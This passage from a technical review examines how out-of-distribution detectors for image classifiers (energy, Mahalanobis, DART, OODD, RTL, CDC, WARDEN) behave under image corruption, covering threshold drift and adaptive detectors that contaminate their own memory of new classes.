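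### Why the theory doesn't transfer to corruption

Domain-sensitivity collapse is a theory about networks trained on one kind of image, then shown another. Yang, Kar and colleagues explicitly exclude ImageNet and CIFAR-10, whose classes cover many kinds of image, and they don't test common corruptions.

On ImageNet, the Mahalanobis distance usually rises under severe corruption on a ResNet-50. Taken literally, the theory predicts that the distance would barely change, because a network that had become insensitive to fog would give foggy and clear trucks similar features. Training on clean photos doesn't require a network to preserve its response to heavy noise, but the ResNet-50 still responds to it.

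*Revisiting Out-of-Distribution Detection in Semantic Difference Space* (Long, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) gives a clearer example of how training limits detection. It proves that a linear classifier, trained under certain assumptions, ends up ignoring every direction in which its classes don't differ. The paper tests this in four dimensions, with four known classes that differ only in the first two. When a new class differed from a known one only in the other two dimensions, MSP, energy and GradNorm all had AUROCs between 49% and 52%.

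The inputs still contained the difference that the classifier's outputs had lost. In the most extreme case, the new class was more than five standard deviations from the known one, so a Mahalanobis score on the raw inputs would have caught almost every example of the new class.

In a deep network, training shapes the features as well. Long and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 on pictures in several styles, such as paintings and sketches, labeled either by object or by style. With object labels, energy detected new objects with an AUROC of 74.2% and KNN with 65.2%. With style labels, the figures were 51.7% and 51.3%, and the other eight post-hoc scores also stayed between 49% and 53%. When feature-based and logit-based scores both drop to chance, a good explanation is that the network has lost the difference between known and new classes, although an untried score might still detect it.

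The networks trained on objects kept some information about style. KNN, which uses the features, distinguished clip art, a style absent from the training data, from familiar styles with an AUROC of 73.7%, while energy, which uses the logits, reached only 56.5%. A difference that has nearly vanished from the logits may still be present in the features, so "lost" has to refer to a particular layer.

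### Which results fit which explanation

The Mahalanobis and ViM reversals on ImageNet are consistent with an outdated reference. On corrupted images, DART with RegNetY had an AUROC of about 93% for scenes and for plants and animals, and 99.4% for textures, so much of the difference between known and new classes must still be present somewhere in the network. Energy's weak result on the ResNet-50 is consistent with some of the difference being lost between the features and the logits, since reversing the last-layer Mahalanobis score would give an AUROC of 78%.

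On ImageNet-O, by contrast, DART with RegNetY fell from 99.8% on clean images to 66.6% on corrupted ones, and none of the 19 other methods did better. No method fell below 50% either, so reversing its ranking would not have helped. For the small vision transformer trained on CIFAR-100, the best average similarly fell from 94.3% on clean images to 72.4% on corrupted ones. In both cases, corruption could have removed part of the difference between known and new classes, or the difference could remain in a form that none of the 20 methods can detect.

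Severity probably matters too. Lee and colleagues tested DART on RegNetY with iNaturalist as the OOD set, apparently using Gaussian noise. When the known and OOD images had the same severity, the AUROC was 100% at severity 1, 99.6% at severity 3 and 90.4% at severity 5. This suggests most of the drop comes at the highest severity. However, DART scored only 95.3% on clean images in the main test, so its tracking errors also affect these numbers.

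The corrupted images still contain some of the missing difference between known and new classes. On the same five OOD sets and corruptions, DART averaged 96.3% with CLIP and 89.1% with RegNetY, so at least part of the shortfall on RegNetY comes from the network or from DART's tracking rather than the corruption.

### A held-out test

A fairer estimate would build the axis from one set of images and test it on another. Li et al. and Long et al. already do this on clean images by training linear classifiers to separate known from new features. Long et al. train theirs on half of the OOD images and an equal number of images from known classes. Each test takes about ten minutes on a single graphics processor, so testing each of the 15 corruptions with each of the five OOD sets would take about half a day per network.

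For each corruption, researchers would split the corrupted images in two, fit several references on one half, and measure AUROC on the other. Every reference should use the same last-layer features as the Mahalanobis score. The table shows the results to expect if each explanation were the only cause.

| Reference | Outdated reference | Lost information |
|---|---|---|
| Class means and covariance from clean training images | Poor, possibly below 50% | About 50% |
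| Class means and covariance from corrupted known images | Close to the clean result | About 50% |
| Axis between corrupted known and corrupted new images | Close to the clean result | About 50% |
| Flexible classifier trained on both groups | Close to the clean result | About 50% |

The second and third rows could also give different results. If the axis works but the updated class means don't, the features still contain the difference, but finding it requires some knowledge of the new classes. Putting different new classes in the two halves would show whether that knowledge carries over to classes not used to fit the axis.

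A low result in the last row would be the best evidence that the difference between known and new classes is lost, though not proof, because a classifier can also fail for lack of training data. Running the same classifier on clean images would show how much of the shortfall is present without corruption.

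## What happens to an alarm threshold set on clean data?

When corruption shifts the scores, a threshold set on clean images can flag most images of known classes, even if the scores still separate known classes from new ones well. In one large study, the ordinary difference between training and test images nearly doubled the false-alarm rate. Unlabeled images can help reset the threshold, but no method can always distinguish a harmless change in known images from the arrival of new classes.

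### The ranking can hold while the threshold fails

Suppose the scores of known images follow a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and those of new images follow the same curve centered at 2. A threshold of 1.28 then flags 10% of known images. The table shows what happens if a corruption changes every score in the same way and the threshold stays at 1.28.

| Change to every score | AUROC | Known images flagged | New images flagged |
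|---|---|---|---|
| None | 92% | 10% | 76% |
| Multiply by 1.48 | 92% | 19% | 87% |
| Add 1 | 92% | 39% | 96% |
| Add 3 | 92% | 96% | 100% |
| Subtract 1 | 92% | 1% | 39% |

In the second row, the average score of known images is still 0, but the scores are more spread out, so 19.3% of these images exceed the threshold. In the last row, false alarms almost disappear, but the detector now misses most new images. An operator who only counts alarms could mistake the drop for an improvement.

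Corruption that shrinks the logits usually moves energy scores up toward the threshold. The Mahalanobis score can move either way.

In *Beyond AUROC & co. for evaluating out-of-distribution detection performance*, Humblot-Renaux, Escalera and Moeslund (2023) criticize the field for comparing detectors with little regard for the threshold. They propose a metric that penalizes a detector when the scores of known and new images lie close together. The metric can reveal a narrow safety margin, but computing it on clean images doesn't show how far fog will move the scores.

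### False alarms on corrupted images

There seem to be no published false-alarm rates, broken down by corruption severity, for energy and Mahalanobis scores at a threshold fixed on clean images. The closest figures come from Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky, who report how many correctly classified images each detector discarded on clean ImageNet and ImageNet-C. They set each threshold on images from new classes, so the scores had very different false-alarm rates even on clean images.

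The bell-curve model allows a rough comparison of the scores at the same alarm rate on clean images. Energy's rise from 19.3% to 67.4% corresponds to a shift of 1.32 standard deviations. With a threshold that flags 10% of correctly classified clean images, the same shift would flag about 51% of the corrupted ones. The same calculation gives 39% for MSP, 45% for Mahalanobis, 48% for KNN and 70% for ViM. So Mahalanobis's measured rate of 92% on ImageNet-C is high largely because its threshold already rejected 59% of the clean images, and corruption may not move its score any further than energy's. These estimates assume that the spread stays constant and leave out misclassified images, which probably trigger more alarms.

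The alarm rate can also rise quickly with severity in other detectors. *DisCoPatch* (Caetano, Viviers and colleagues, 2025) reports results for MOODv2, a detector built on a large transformer pretrained to reconstruct hidden parts of images. With the usual definition of FPR95, its figures mean that a threshold accepting 95% of clean images flagged 17.5% of foggy images at severity 1 and 88.6% at severity 5. The paper counts corrupted images as OOD, so it considers the higher rate a success.

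*Laws of Learning Dynamics and the Core of Learners* (2026) applied a frozen threshold to a different score on CIFAR-10-C. Averaged over the 15 corruptions, the share of rejected images rose from 35% at severity 1 to 68% at severity 5, while the classifier's accuracy on all images fell from 91% to 70%. At severity 5, the classifier labeled 94% of the accepted images correctly, so the threshold removed many errors. But these figures imply that it had also labeled more than half of the rejected images correctly. *Reject Illegal Inputs with Generative Classifier Derived from Any Discriminative Classifier* (2020) had already found that rejections rose with severity on this dataset.

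The type of corruption also matters. *Predicted Class Correction* (2026) tested conformal prediction, which gives each image a set of plausible classes instead of a single answer. A class enters the set if it passes a threshold, which in this test came from clean images. An empty set works like an alarm because it means no known class passed the threshold.

| Corruption, severity | Empty set | Set contains the true class | Set contains only wrong classes |
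|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness, 3 | 6% | 84% | 10% |
| Brightness, 5 | 10% | 75% | 15% |
| Defocus blur, 3 | 27% | 50% | 23% |
| Defocus blur, 5 | 50% | 23% | 27% |
| Contrast, 3 | 17% | 60% | 23% |
| Contrast, 5 | 76% | 5% | 19% |
| Elastic transformation, 3 | 11% | 71% | 18% |
| Elastic transformation, 5 | 16% | 26% | 57% |

At severity 5, the contrast change and the elastic transformation both do great damage, but only the contrast change produces many alarms. With the elastic transformation, more than half of the images get a conformal set containing only wrong classes. So a low alarm rate doesn't show that the classifier is still accurate. Conformal sets aren't OOD scores, so these percentages don't apply to energy or Mahalanobis scores.

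### Ordinary drift can double the rate

Thresholds can fail even when the inputs have no fog or noise. *Self-Poisoning in Adaptive Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Balachandran, 2026) is mainly about detectors that contaminate their own memory banks as they adapt, but it also tests fixed thresholds in 96 settings. These combine image, text and document datasets with several kinds of network, including ResNet-18, CLIP and the language model RoBERTa.

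The score was a nearest-neighbor distance after whitening, which rescales the features so that the training data vary equally in all directions, so it is related to the Mahalanobis score. Balachandran set each threshold on training data to give 10% false alarms. On ordinary test data from the known classes, the false alarm rate averaged 19.4%, almost the same as in the example where the spread grew by a factor of 1.48. A threshold set on held-out test data gave 10.0%.

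The cause was mainly a change in the features' variance, so correcting only their mean closed none of the gap. Correcting both the mean and the variance, using the true values for the known test data, closed about 75% of it, which would bring the rate down to roughly 12%. When the detector had to estimate the correction from the incoming data, the correction closed only about 38% of the gap.

This is ordinary train–test drift, much milder than the standard corruptions at high severity. Some of it may arise because whitening is fitted to the training examples, so new examples from the same source can look more spread out. Setting aside clean images before training and using them only to set the threshold would avoid this effect, but the threshold still wouldn't account for corruptions such as fog.

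### Resetting the threshold without labels

If a detector simply flags the top 10% of recent inputs, new classes in the stream distort the result. They take up some of the alarms, and the threshold ends up higher than it needs to be for the known inputs. Balachandran's method, certified decontaminated calibration (CDC), allows for them without trying to work out which inputs are new:

1. For each recent input, compute the share of stored training scores that are at least as high as its own. Without drift, this share exceeds one half for about half of the known inputs. New inputs usually have high scores, so their shares are small.
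2. Estimate the proportion of new inputs from the shortfall. If only 46% of the shares exceed one half, the estimate is 1 − 0.46/0.5 = 8%. Add a margin for sampling error.
3. Multiply the target rate by the estimated proportion of known inputs. With a 10% target and an estimate of 8%, the detector should flag the top 9.2% of the stream, or slightly less to allow for sampling error.
4. Repeat the calculation as new inputs arrive.

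Suppose that 50 of every 1,000 inputs are new, rather than the 80 implied by the 8% estimate. The detector flags 92 inputs. Even if all 92 were known, the false-alarm rate would be 92/950, or 9.7%. If they included all 50 new inputs, the rate would be 42/950, or 4.4%. The false-alarm rate therefore stays at or below its target whatever scores the new inputs get, as long as the method doesn't underestimate how many new inputs there are.

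Upward drift in the scores helps preserve the guarantee, because it makes known inputs look new and so raises the estimated proportion of new inputs. Corruption that lowers the scores has the opposite effect and can break the guarantee. Strong filtering, for example, lowered the Mahalanobis score on brain recordings. Even so, with 5% new inputs the false-alarm rate could rise only to about 10.5%, apart from sampling error. The user can also replace the estimate with a fixed upper limit on the proportion of new inputs.

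Balachandran tested CDC in 1,695 cases where drift had raised the false alarm rate to at least 12% and at most 10% of the inputs were new. CDC lowered the rate to below 10% in every case, and to 4.2% on average. But it typically caught about two thirds as many new inputs as a threshold set with labeled test data.

None of these tests used the standard corruptions. The method sets its threshold from recent inputs, so it should adapt to steady fog. But its guarantee assumes that those inputs come from one distribution, and a sudden change from clear weather to fog would break that assumption until enough foggy images had arrived.

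Resetting the threshold also can't repair a bad ranking, such as that of the plain Mahalanobis score on equally corrupted ImageNet images.

### Why drift and new classes can look the same

Balachandran proves that some of CDC's loss of detection is unavoidable, using two hypothetical cases that produce identical unlabeled scores. In both, the original threshold flagged 10% of known inputs, and the detector now receives 1,000 more.

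| | Harmless drift | New classes |
|---|---|---|
| Known inputs | 1,000 | 900 |
| New inputs | 0 | 100 |
| Known inputs above the old threshold | 190 | 90 |
| New inputs above the old threshold | 0 | 100 |
| All inputs above the old threshold | 190 | 190 |

The 100 new inputs score in the same range as the known inputs already above the threshold. In the first situation, the right response is to raise the threshold until only 100 of the 190 inputs remain above it, which brings false alarms back to 10%. In the second, the old threshold needs no change, since it caught every new input at the intended false-alarm rate.

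Without labels, a method can't tell which situation it is in and has to treat both alike. If it raises the threshold, it catches only 100/190 of the new inputs in the second situation, or 53%. In general, if α is the target false-alarm rate and π the proportion of new inputs, a method that controls false alarms in the first situation can catch at most

α / (π + α(1 − π))

of the new inputs in the second. With a 10% target, the limit is 92% when 1% of inputs are new and 69% when 5% are.

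This limit is a worst case. New classes often score well above the highest known inputs, and a method can then do better than the limit. Labels would remove the ambiguity, and other evidence could help. For example, a camera operator who knows that fog has just rolled in has a reason to expect drift. An assumption about how common new classes are can also settle extreme cases. If at most 10% of inputs can be new and the detector flags 80%, most of those alarms must be false.

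### Would other training images change the verdict?

A threshold can also misclassify inputs because the detector learned from a limited sample. Lee and Kang (2026), in *Verdict Instability of OOD Scores under Reference Resampling*, measured this effect by repeatedly redrawing the reference set, the labeled examples from which a detector computes its class means. They kept the network fixed and scored each input by its ordinary distance to the nearest class mean, with an extra term for inputs unusually close to the overall mean.

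The standard deviation of an input's score across the redrawn sets is its *verdict instability*, T. If the score s varies roughly along a bell curve, the chance that another reference set would put it on the other side of the threshold t is

Φ(−|s − t| / T),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. For most inputs, T is close to the spread of the assigned class in the direction of the input, divided by the square root of the number of reference examples in that class.

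Suppose the spread is 2, the class has 400 examples and the threshold is 10. Then T is 0.1, and an image that scores 10.05 has a 31% chance of falling below the threshold with another reference set. With 1,600 examples, T falls to 0.05 and the chance falls to 16%.

The nearest class can also change. Across six settings, including CIFAR-10, ImageNet and photos of skin lesions, it changed in 4.5% to 9.9% of redraws on average. For the smallest skin-lesion class, which has 80 examples, it changed in 26% of redraws.

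Lee and Kang didn't test corrupted images, and corruption causes a different kind of error. Suppose fog raises a truck's score from 8 to 12 in the same example. With T at 0.1, the foggy truck lies 20 standard deviations above the threshold, so a threshold set on practically any clean reference set would flag it. Collecting more clean images makes this false alarm more consistent but doesn't correct it. Redrawing the reference set can't expose the bias either, because every redrawn set contains only clean images.

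A high score also doesn't reliably indicate an unstable verdict. Lee and Kang found that new inputs tend to lie in directions where the known classes vary little, which makes their distances more reproducible. When they set aside the inputs with the highest Mahalanobis scores, the verdicts on the rest were less stable than when they set aside inputs at random. Energy scores gave the same result on CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, but not on the skin lesions.

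The threshold's sampling error is usually small. When a 10% threshold is set using 1,000 held-out clean images, the true false-alarm rate on clean images typically differs from 10% by about one percentage point. MOODv2's false-alarm rate in heavy fog was more than 80 points above its clean rate, far more than a larger clean sample could correct.

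## Can the scores be repaired without retraining the classifier?

Without retraining the classifier, a detector that keeps learning from the images it receives can recover much of the performance that energy and Mahalanobis scores lose under joint corruption. In the main ImageNet test by Lee and colleagues, their detector DART reached an AUROC of 89.1% on corrupted images, compared with 80.0% for the next-best score. But such a detector has to estimate which images show new classes, and its mistakes affect its later estimates. DART's AUROC fell to 70.3% when 90% of the images in each batch showed known classes. When new inputs were rare and arrived in clusters, some adaptive detectors did worse than they would have without adapting.

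Simpler repairs fix only part of the problem. Scaling feature vectors to length one, as in Mahalanobis++, raised the average AUROC above 50% on both ImageNet networks, but much of the loss remained. Resetting the threshold corrects the false-alarm rate but not the ranking of images by score. The repairs below replace the network's normalization statistics, the scoring rule, or the detector's record of what known and new images look like.

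### Normalization statistics from test batches

Benz and colleagues raised a ResNet-50's average accuracy on ImageNet-C by almost ten points when they replaced its stored batch-normalization statistics with statistics from the current test batch.

Better accuracy doesn't guarantee better OOD detection, because images of new classes also affect the batch statistics. Suppose that in fog, one channel averages 3 for known images and 5 for new ones, with a standard deviation of 0.25 in each group. The table shows the group averages after normalization with the batch's mean and standard deviation.

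| Known images in the batch | Average known image | Average new image |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | −0.3 | 2.8 |
| 50% | −1.0 | 1.0 |
| 10% | −2.8 | 0.3 |

If the stored class mean for this channel is 0, a Mahalanobis score ranks the images correctly when 90% of them are known, can't separate the groups when half are known, and ranks them backwards when only 10% are. The groups are eight standard deviations apart in every row, so the channel still has the information needed to separate them. The score fails because the stored class mean is in the wrong place.

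In this invented example, the repair works best when new classes are rare. Real networks have many channels and layers, so we can't use the example to predict how much detection would improve or worsen. Lee and colleagues keep the stored statistics throughout, so their results don't show this either. A useful test would compute energy and Mahalanobis scores with both sets of statistics, at several proportions of new images.

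The repair also changes the classifier's predictions, and it isn't available for most vision transformers, which have no batch normalization.

### A scoring rule fitted to the test images

Energy and MSP score each image on its own. Fan, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Test-Time Linear Out-of-Distribution Detection*, use a whole group of test images to correct the individual scores. Their method, RTL, takes three steps:

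1. Compute an ordinary score, such as MSP or energy, for every test image.
2. Fit a linear regression that predicts these scores from the images' features.
3. Use the regression's prediction for each image in place of its original score.

The correction relies on images with similar features having similar scores. If one photo of a new class gets a very confident prediction while similar photos don't, the regression pulls that photo's score toward theirs. A variant called RTL++ sets aside the images that fit the regression worst and then refits it.

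Fan, Wang and colleagues (2022) introduced the idea in *A Simple Test-Time Method for Out-of-Distribution Detection*. They observed that a flat boundary could almost separate the features of clean ImageNet photos from those of four OOD datasets.

On clean ImageNet, RTL raised average AUROC from 79.3% to 86.7% for MSP and from 82.7% to 84.9% for energy, according to the *Appendix of Test-Time Linear Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2024). Energy did slightly worse on textures with RTL than without it.

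Fan, Liu and colleagues also prove that RTL can recover a perfect ranking. They assume that some weighted sum of the features separates all known images from all new ones by a margin *t*, and that the original score equals this sum plus independent random errors of scale ν. If the features vary in *r* independent directions, RTL recovers the ranking with probability at least 1 − δ when

t/ν > 2√(2r log(2r/δ)).

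(The theorem has an alternative condition that depends on the number of images.) With *r* = 2 and δ = 0.05, the margin must be at least 8.4 times the error scale. But with errors that small, the original score would misrank fewer than one pair in ten million, leaving almost nothing to repair. So the theorem doesn't explain RTL's large gains.

RTL's assumption of independent errors also fits corruption poorly. If fog shifts the scores of all images with similar features in the same wrong direction, the regression learns that error too. If a Mahalanobis score ranks images backwards, RTL would probably rank them backwards as well.

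RTL needs many images as well. With fewer images than features, the regression can usually reproduce every original score exactly, so RTL has no effect. In a test on CIFAR-10 with 128 features, RTL left MSP unchanged with 60 images and lowered its AUROC by 4.9 points with 120. It raised the AUROC by 2.2 points with 600 images and by 6.1 points with 12,000.

An online version adds each new batch to the regression. With a ResNet-50's 2,048 features and batches of 200 images, the scores wouldn't change much during roughly the first ten batches. The online version also gives old and recent batches equal weight, so images from clear weather would still influence the scores long after fog arrived.

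### A growing record of new classes

KNN compares each image with stored features from the training set. Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *OODD*, add a second record, which the detector builds from unusual test images:

1. Before deployment, crop each training image in several random ways and keep the crop that the classifier is most confident about. Store the features of the most confident half of these crops in each class. This ID dictionary never changes.
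2. Measure how similar each test image is to its *K*-th closest entry in the ID dictionary.
3. Put the features of the least similar test images in an OOD dictionary of fixed size. When it is full, a more unusual image replaces the least unusual entry.
4. Score each image by its similarity to the OOD dictionary minus its similarity to the ID dictionary.

The first photo of an unfamiliar kind may go undetected, but later ones resemble entries already in the OOD dictionary. The dictionary starts with low-confidence crops of training images to keep early scores from varying too much.

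On clean CIFAR-100, OODD raised the AUROC on far-OOD datasets to 93.6%, compared with 82.4% for KNN. On near-OOD datasets it reached 82.1%, only 2 points above KNN. Unusual-looking known images are harder to keep out of the OOD dictionary when the new classes resemble the known ones.

Yang, Zhu and colleagues also added an OOD dictionary to the energy score. The score's AUROC on far-OOD images rose from 79.8% to 87.7% on CIFAR-100 but only from 89.5% to 90.0% on ImageNet. They suggest the gain is smaller than KNN's because the dictionary stores features, while energy depends on logits.

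### Tracking both references with DART

DART needs no record of the training images. Its two running averages, called prototypes, stand in for the true averages that define the oracle axis. The method works as follows:

1. In the first batch, compute the MSP of every image. Otsu's method, which picks the cutoff that maximizes the variance between two groups, then splits the images into "known" and "new".
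2. At several layers of the network, average the features of each group. These averages are the first prototypes.
3. In the next batch, score each image at each layer as on the oracle axis, by b/(a + b), with *a* and *b* now its distances to the known and new prototypes.
4. Split the images again at each layer, using Otsu's method on these scores. Leave out any image unusually far from its assigned prototype and average the rest of each group.
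5. Move each prototype 20% of the way to its group's new average.
6. Average an image's scores over the layers to get its final score.
7. Every tenth batch, check whether the prototypes have swapped places.

Suppose there is one feature and the prototypes are at 0 (known) and 10 (new). Fog raises the feature by 4 in every image. The average known image, now at 4, scores 6/(4 + 6) = 0.60, and the average new image, now at 14, scores 4/(14 + 4) = 0.22. These scores still separate the two groups, so DART moves the prototypes to 0.8 and 10.8 after the first foggy batch. After ten batches, the prototypes have covered 89% of the distance to the foggy averages of 4 and 14.

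DART can fail when the jump is larger. If the fog raises the feature by 8, the average known image scores 0.20 and the average new one 0.31, so DART labels the first foggy batch backwards.

The prototypes can also start out swapped if MSP gets the first batch wrong. The known prototype then lies among the new images, which keep getting the label "known", and each update reinforces the mistake. Flip correction (step 7) checks for this by averaging the features of the images that MSP currently labels known. It swaps the prototypes if the known prototype is more than twice as far from that average as the new prototype is and also points in a less similar direction.

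On CIFAR-100 with equally corrupted images, flip correction raised the average AUROC from 74.3% to 77.7%. Fusing the layers lowered the standard deviation across corruptions from 26 points for the best single block to 17 points.

DART is also cheap to run. Its prototypes for a ResNet-50 take up 0.04 megabytes, while OODD's dictionaries take up about 5.3 gigabytes.

### Results on corrupted images

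Lee and colleagues tested RTL and OODD on equally corrupted known and new images. The table gives average AUROCs. "Best frozen score" is the highest result on each network among the scores that don't learn during the test.

| | RegNetY, ImageNet | ResNet-50, ImageNet | WideResNet, CIFAR-100 | ViT-Tiny, CIFAR-100 | Swin-T, CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Energy | 76.2% | 60.8% | 64.3% | 61.2% | 68.4% |
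| KNN | 37.8% | 58.8% | 65.4% | 56.8% | 64.9% |
| Best frozen score | 80.0% | 86.5% | 68.4% | 66.3% | 73.4% |
| RTL | 78.3% | 68.3% | 62.3% | 58.7% | 63.6% |
| OODD | 73.7% | 84.3% | 83.6% | 72.4% | 53.8% |
| DART | 89.1% | 87.4% | 77.7% | 68.6% | 81.3% |

RTL beat energy on both ImageNet networks but not on the CIFAR-100 ones. DART beat the best frozen score on every network, although on the ResNet-50 its average was less than a point above ODIN's. Its scores there ranged from above 99% on Places, SUN and iNaturalist to 58.8% on ImageNet-O, where Mahalanobis++ reached 77.5%.

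On Textures with the ResNet-50, DART had an unusual combination of scores, with an AUROC of 79.8% and an FPR95 of 23.8%. In the bell-curve model, a score with that AUROC would have an FPR95 of about 68%. DART's figures would make sense if it ranked the images almost perfectly in about four fifths of the batches and almost exactly backwards in the rest. Swapped prototypes would cause this kind of failure. Someone relying on the detector might prefer a weaker score that fails less abruptly.

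DART's performance also depends on which score makes the starting guess on the first batch. In a separate ResNet-50 test, switching that score from MSP to ODIN raised DART's average AUROC from 88.0% to 93.8%, while switching from MSP to energy lowered it to 84.4%.

OODD's results are further evidence that a fixed record of clean training images is not always harmful. OODD keeps such a record, yet it beat DART by 6 points on the WideResNet and 4 on ViT-Tiny. It also beat KNN, which has a similar record but no OOD dictionary, by 18 points on the WideResNet, 25 on the ResNet-50 and 36 on RegNetY. Evidently, an outdated record of known classes can still be useful alongside a current record of new ones. On Swin-T, however, OODD did 11 points worse than KNN.

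It isn't clear how OODD reached an AUROC of 85.8% on RegNetY with corrupted iNaturalist images. In the same test, KNN tended to rate new images as more familiar than known ones, with an AUROC of 24.1%. At the threshold where it flagged 5% of known images, it flagged only about 1% of new ones. If OODD had chosen its entries by the same ranking, its OOD dictionary would have held mostly known images. Its use of confident crops, or the low-confidence crops it starts with, may have changed which images entered the dictionary. Counting the known images in the dictionary would help explain the result.

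### When DART's guesses fail

Half the images in each of these test batches showed new classes, far more than most systems would encounter. Lee and colleagues varied this proportion on a ResNet-50, with iNaturalist as the OOD set. They also tried a more stable version that starts with five balanced batches and moves the prototypes only 5% of the way each time.

| Known images in each batch | DART | DART, stabilized |
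|---|---|---|
| 10% | 84.7% | – |
| 50% | 96.5% | – |
| 80% | 93.9% | – |
| 90% | 70.3% | 96.2% |
| 95% | – | 95.3% |
| 99% | – | 89.2% |

Otsu's method always produces two groups, even if every image in the batch is known. Suppose a batch has 180 known images and 20 new ones. If DART correctly labels the 20 as new but also labels 40 known images as new, two thirds of the "new" group is known, and the prototype moves toward the known images.

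The stabilized version works much better, but it combines two changes, five balanced batches and slower prototypes, so the experiment doesn't show how much each contributes. Nobody can guarantee balanced batches without knowing which images are new. The slower prototypes would take longer to adjust to sudden fog, because in ten batches they cover only 40% of the distance to a new average, compared with 89% for the standard version.

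Wrong labels also explain why DART's AUROC fell below 1% when the known images were much more heavily corrupted than the new ones. Reversing the ranking would raise the AUROC above 99%, so DART had separated the two groups but swapped their labels. Lee and colleagues suspect that MSP was lower for the badly corrupted known images than for the clearer new ones. If so, flip correction, which relies on MSP, would not have fixed the labels.

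DART also can't start from a single image, because one image can't form two groups. For streams of single images, Lee and colleagues first filled a warm-up buffer with equal numbers of known and new images, then used each later image to update only the nearer prototype. They tested this on RegNetY, apparently with clean images. With a buffer of 20, the AUROC was 93.7% on iNaturalist but 68.7% on Places, compared with 96.3% on Places using ordinary batches. A buffer of 200 raised the Places result to only 76.1%.

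### Self-poisoning

An adaptive detector can get worse if it adds known inputs to its record of new ones. Balachandran calls this self-poisoning and measures it in the same 96 settings used for the fixed thresholds. The main test used a detector modeled on OODD that adds a fixed share of each batch to its OOD dictionary.

When new inputs are rare, such a rule inevitably adds known inputs by mistake. Suppose the detector adds the most unusual 10% of each batch, and 1% of all inputs are new. After 10,000 inputs, it has added 1,000 entries, but only 100 inputs were new. At least 90% of the dictionary therefore consists of known inputs, even if the detector ranks every input perfectly.

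Feedback can make this worse. A known input in the OOD dictionary makes similar known inputs look new, so the detector is more likely to add them as well. Balachandran models this with a straight line. If ρ is the share of known inputs already in the dictionary, the share among the next additions is

q = a + bρ.

Here *a* is the error rate with a clean dictionary and *b* is the strength of the feedback. If *b* is less than 1, the dictionary settles where q = ρ, which gives ρ = a/(1 − b), capped at 1. The next table shows the ρ this formula gives for Balachandran's measured values.

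| New inputs in the stream | *a* | *b* | Long-run share of known inputs in the dictionary |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.94 | 0.03 | 97% |
| 5% | 0.51 | 0.42 | 88% |
| 10% | 0.17 | 0.77 | 74% |
| 50% | 0.02 | 0.90 | 20% |

When only 1% of inputs are new, feedback hardly matters. The dictionary fills with known inputs because the detector keeps adding entries even when nothing new arrives. As new inputs become more common, feedback matters more, but the dictionary is also less contaminated with known inputs.

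Adaptation did the most damage when new inputs arrived in clusters, because the detector then received long runs of known inputs. In clustered streams with at most 10% new inputs, adaptation lowered the detector's AUROC by an average of 16.3 points, and by 11.4 points in a repeat with new random seeds. When 1% of inputs were new, adaptation did harm in all 96 settings. The detector also flagged almost nothing, so an operator would have seen few false alarms and might not have noticed the problem.

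Adding fewer entries reduced the harm but didn't remove it. In a smaller test, the detector lost an average of 8 points when it added 5% of each batch and 37 points when it added half. Detectors that instead extend their record of known classes lost only 2.6 points in the main test.

Unlike this imitation, the original OODD chooses entries by their similarity to the fixed ID dictionary, so mistakes in the OOD dictionary don't affect later choices. The OOD dictionary can still fill up with known images, and Yang, Zhu and colleagues found that detection declined when they made it very large. They also shuffled 100 new images among 10,000 known ones. With their usual dictionary size of 2,048 for that dataset, at least 95% of the entries in a full dictionary would have to be known images. The AUROC still settled after a few batches, but a shuffled stream doesn't contain the long runs of known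 inputs that did the most damage in Balachandran's tests.

Lee and colleagues got their main results for OODD and DART on streams in which half the images are new, which favors both methods. Balachandran didn't test DART, but DART also learns from its own labels, so clustered new images could plausibly cause similar trouble.

### A gate for new entries

Balachandran's remedy, WARDEN, adds an input to the OOD dictionary only when there is strong evidence that the input is new. It compares each candidate's original score with the scores of a reserved set of known inputs. This comparison doesn't use the dictionary, which removes the feedback. WARDEN can also admit nothing, so a long run of known inputs doesn't force it to add some of them by mistake.

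The gate requires strong evidence to admit an input. In Balachandran's example settings, with a reserve of 1,500 and batches of 64, an input can enter only if its score is in roughly the top 0.6% of the reserve. The threshold is stricter when few inputs in the batch stand out. With these settings, the gate admits nothing unless at least nine inputs in the same batch have extreme scores, so it can admit a cluster of new inputs but not isolated ones.

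In the main tests, known inputs made up at most 11.1% of WARDEN's dictionary, compared with over 90% without the gate. The false-alarm rate averaged 5.6%, with a target of 10%.

But the gate prevents harm without improving detection. WARDEN ranks inputs by the original score, so its AUROC is the same as without adaptation. If that score were the plain Mahalanobis distance on corrupted ImageNet images, the ranking would still be backwards. WARDEN does use the dictionary to decide which inputs to flag, and it reserves half of its false-alarm allowance for this. As a result, it caught a median of 11 percentage points fewer new inputs than the original score alone at the same false-alarm target.

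Balachandran concludes that adaptation doesn't improve the ranking on whitened features like these. But OODD's dictionary produces large gains on corrupted images, which suggests that the conclusion doesn't hold everywhere. Differences in the features, the kind of shift and the proportion of new inputs could all contribute to the disagreement.

The guarantee also depends on the reserve resembling the known inputs the detector currently receives. In Balachandran's tests it did, because the reserve came from held-out test data. If the reserve consisted of clear photos, fog could make known objects score high enough to pass the gate. Preventing this would require collecting foggy images that show only known classes.
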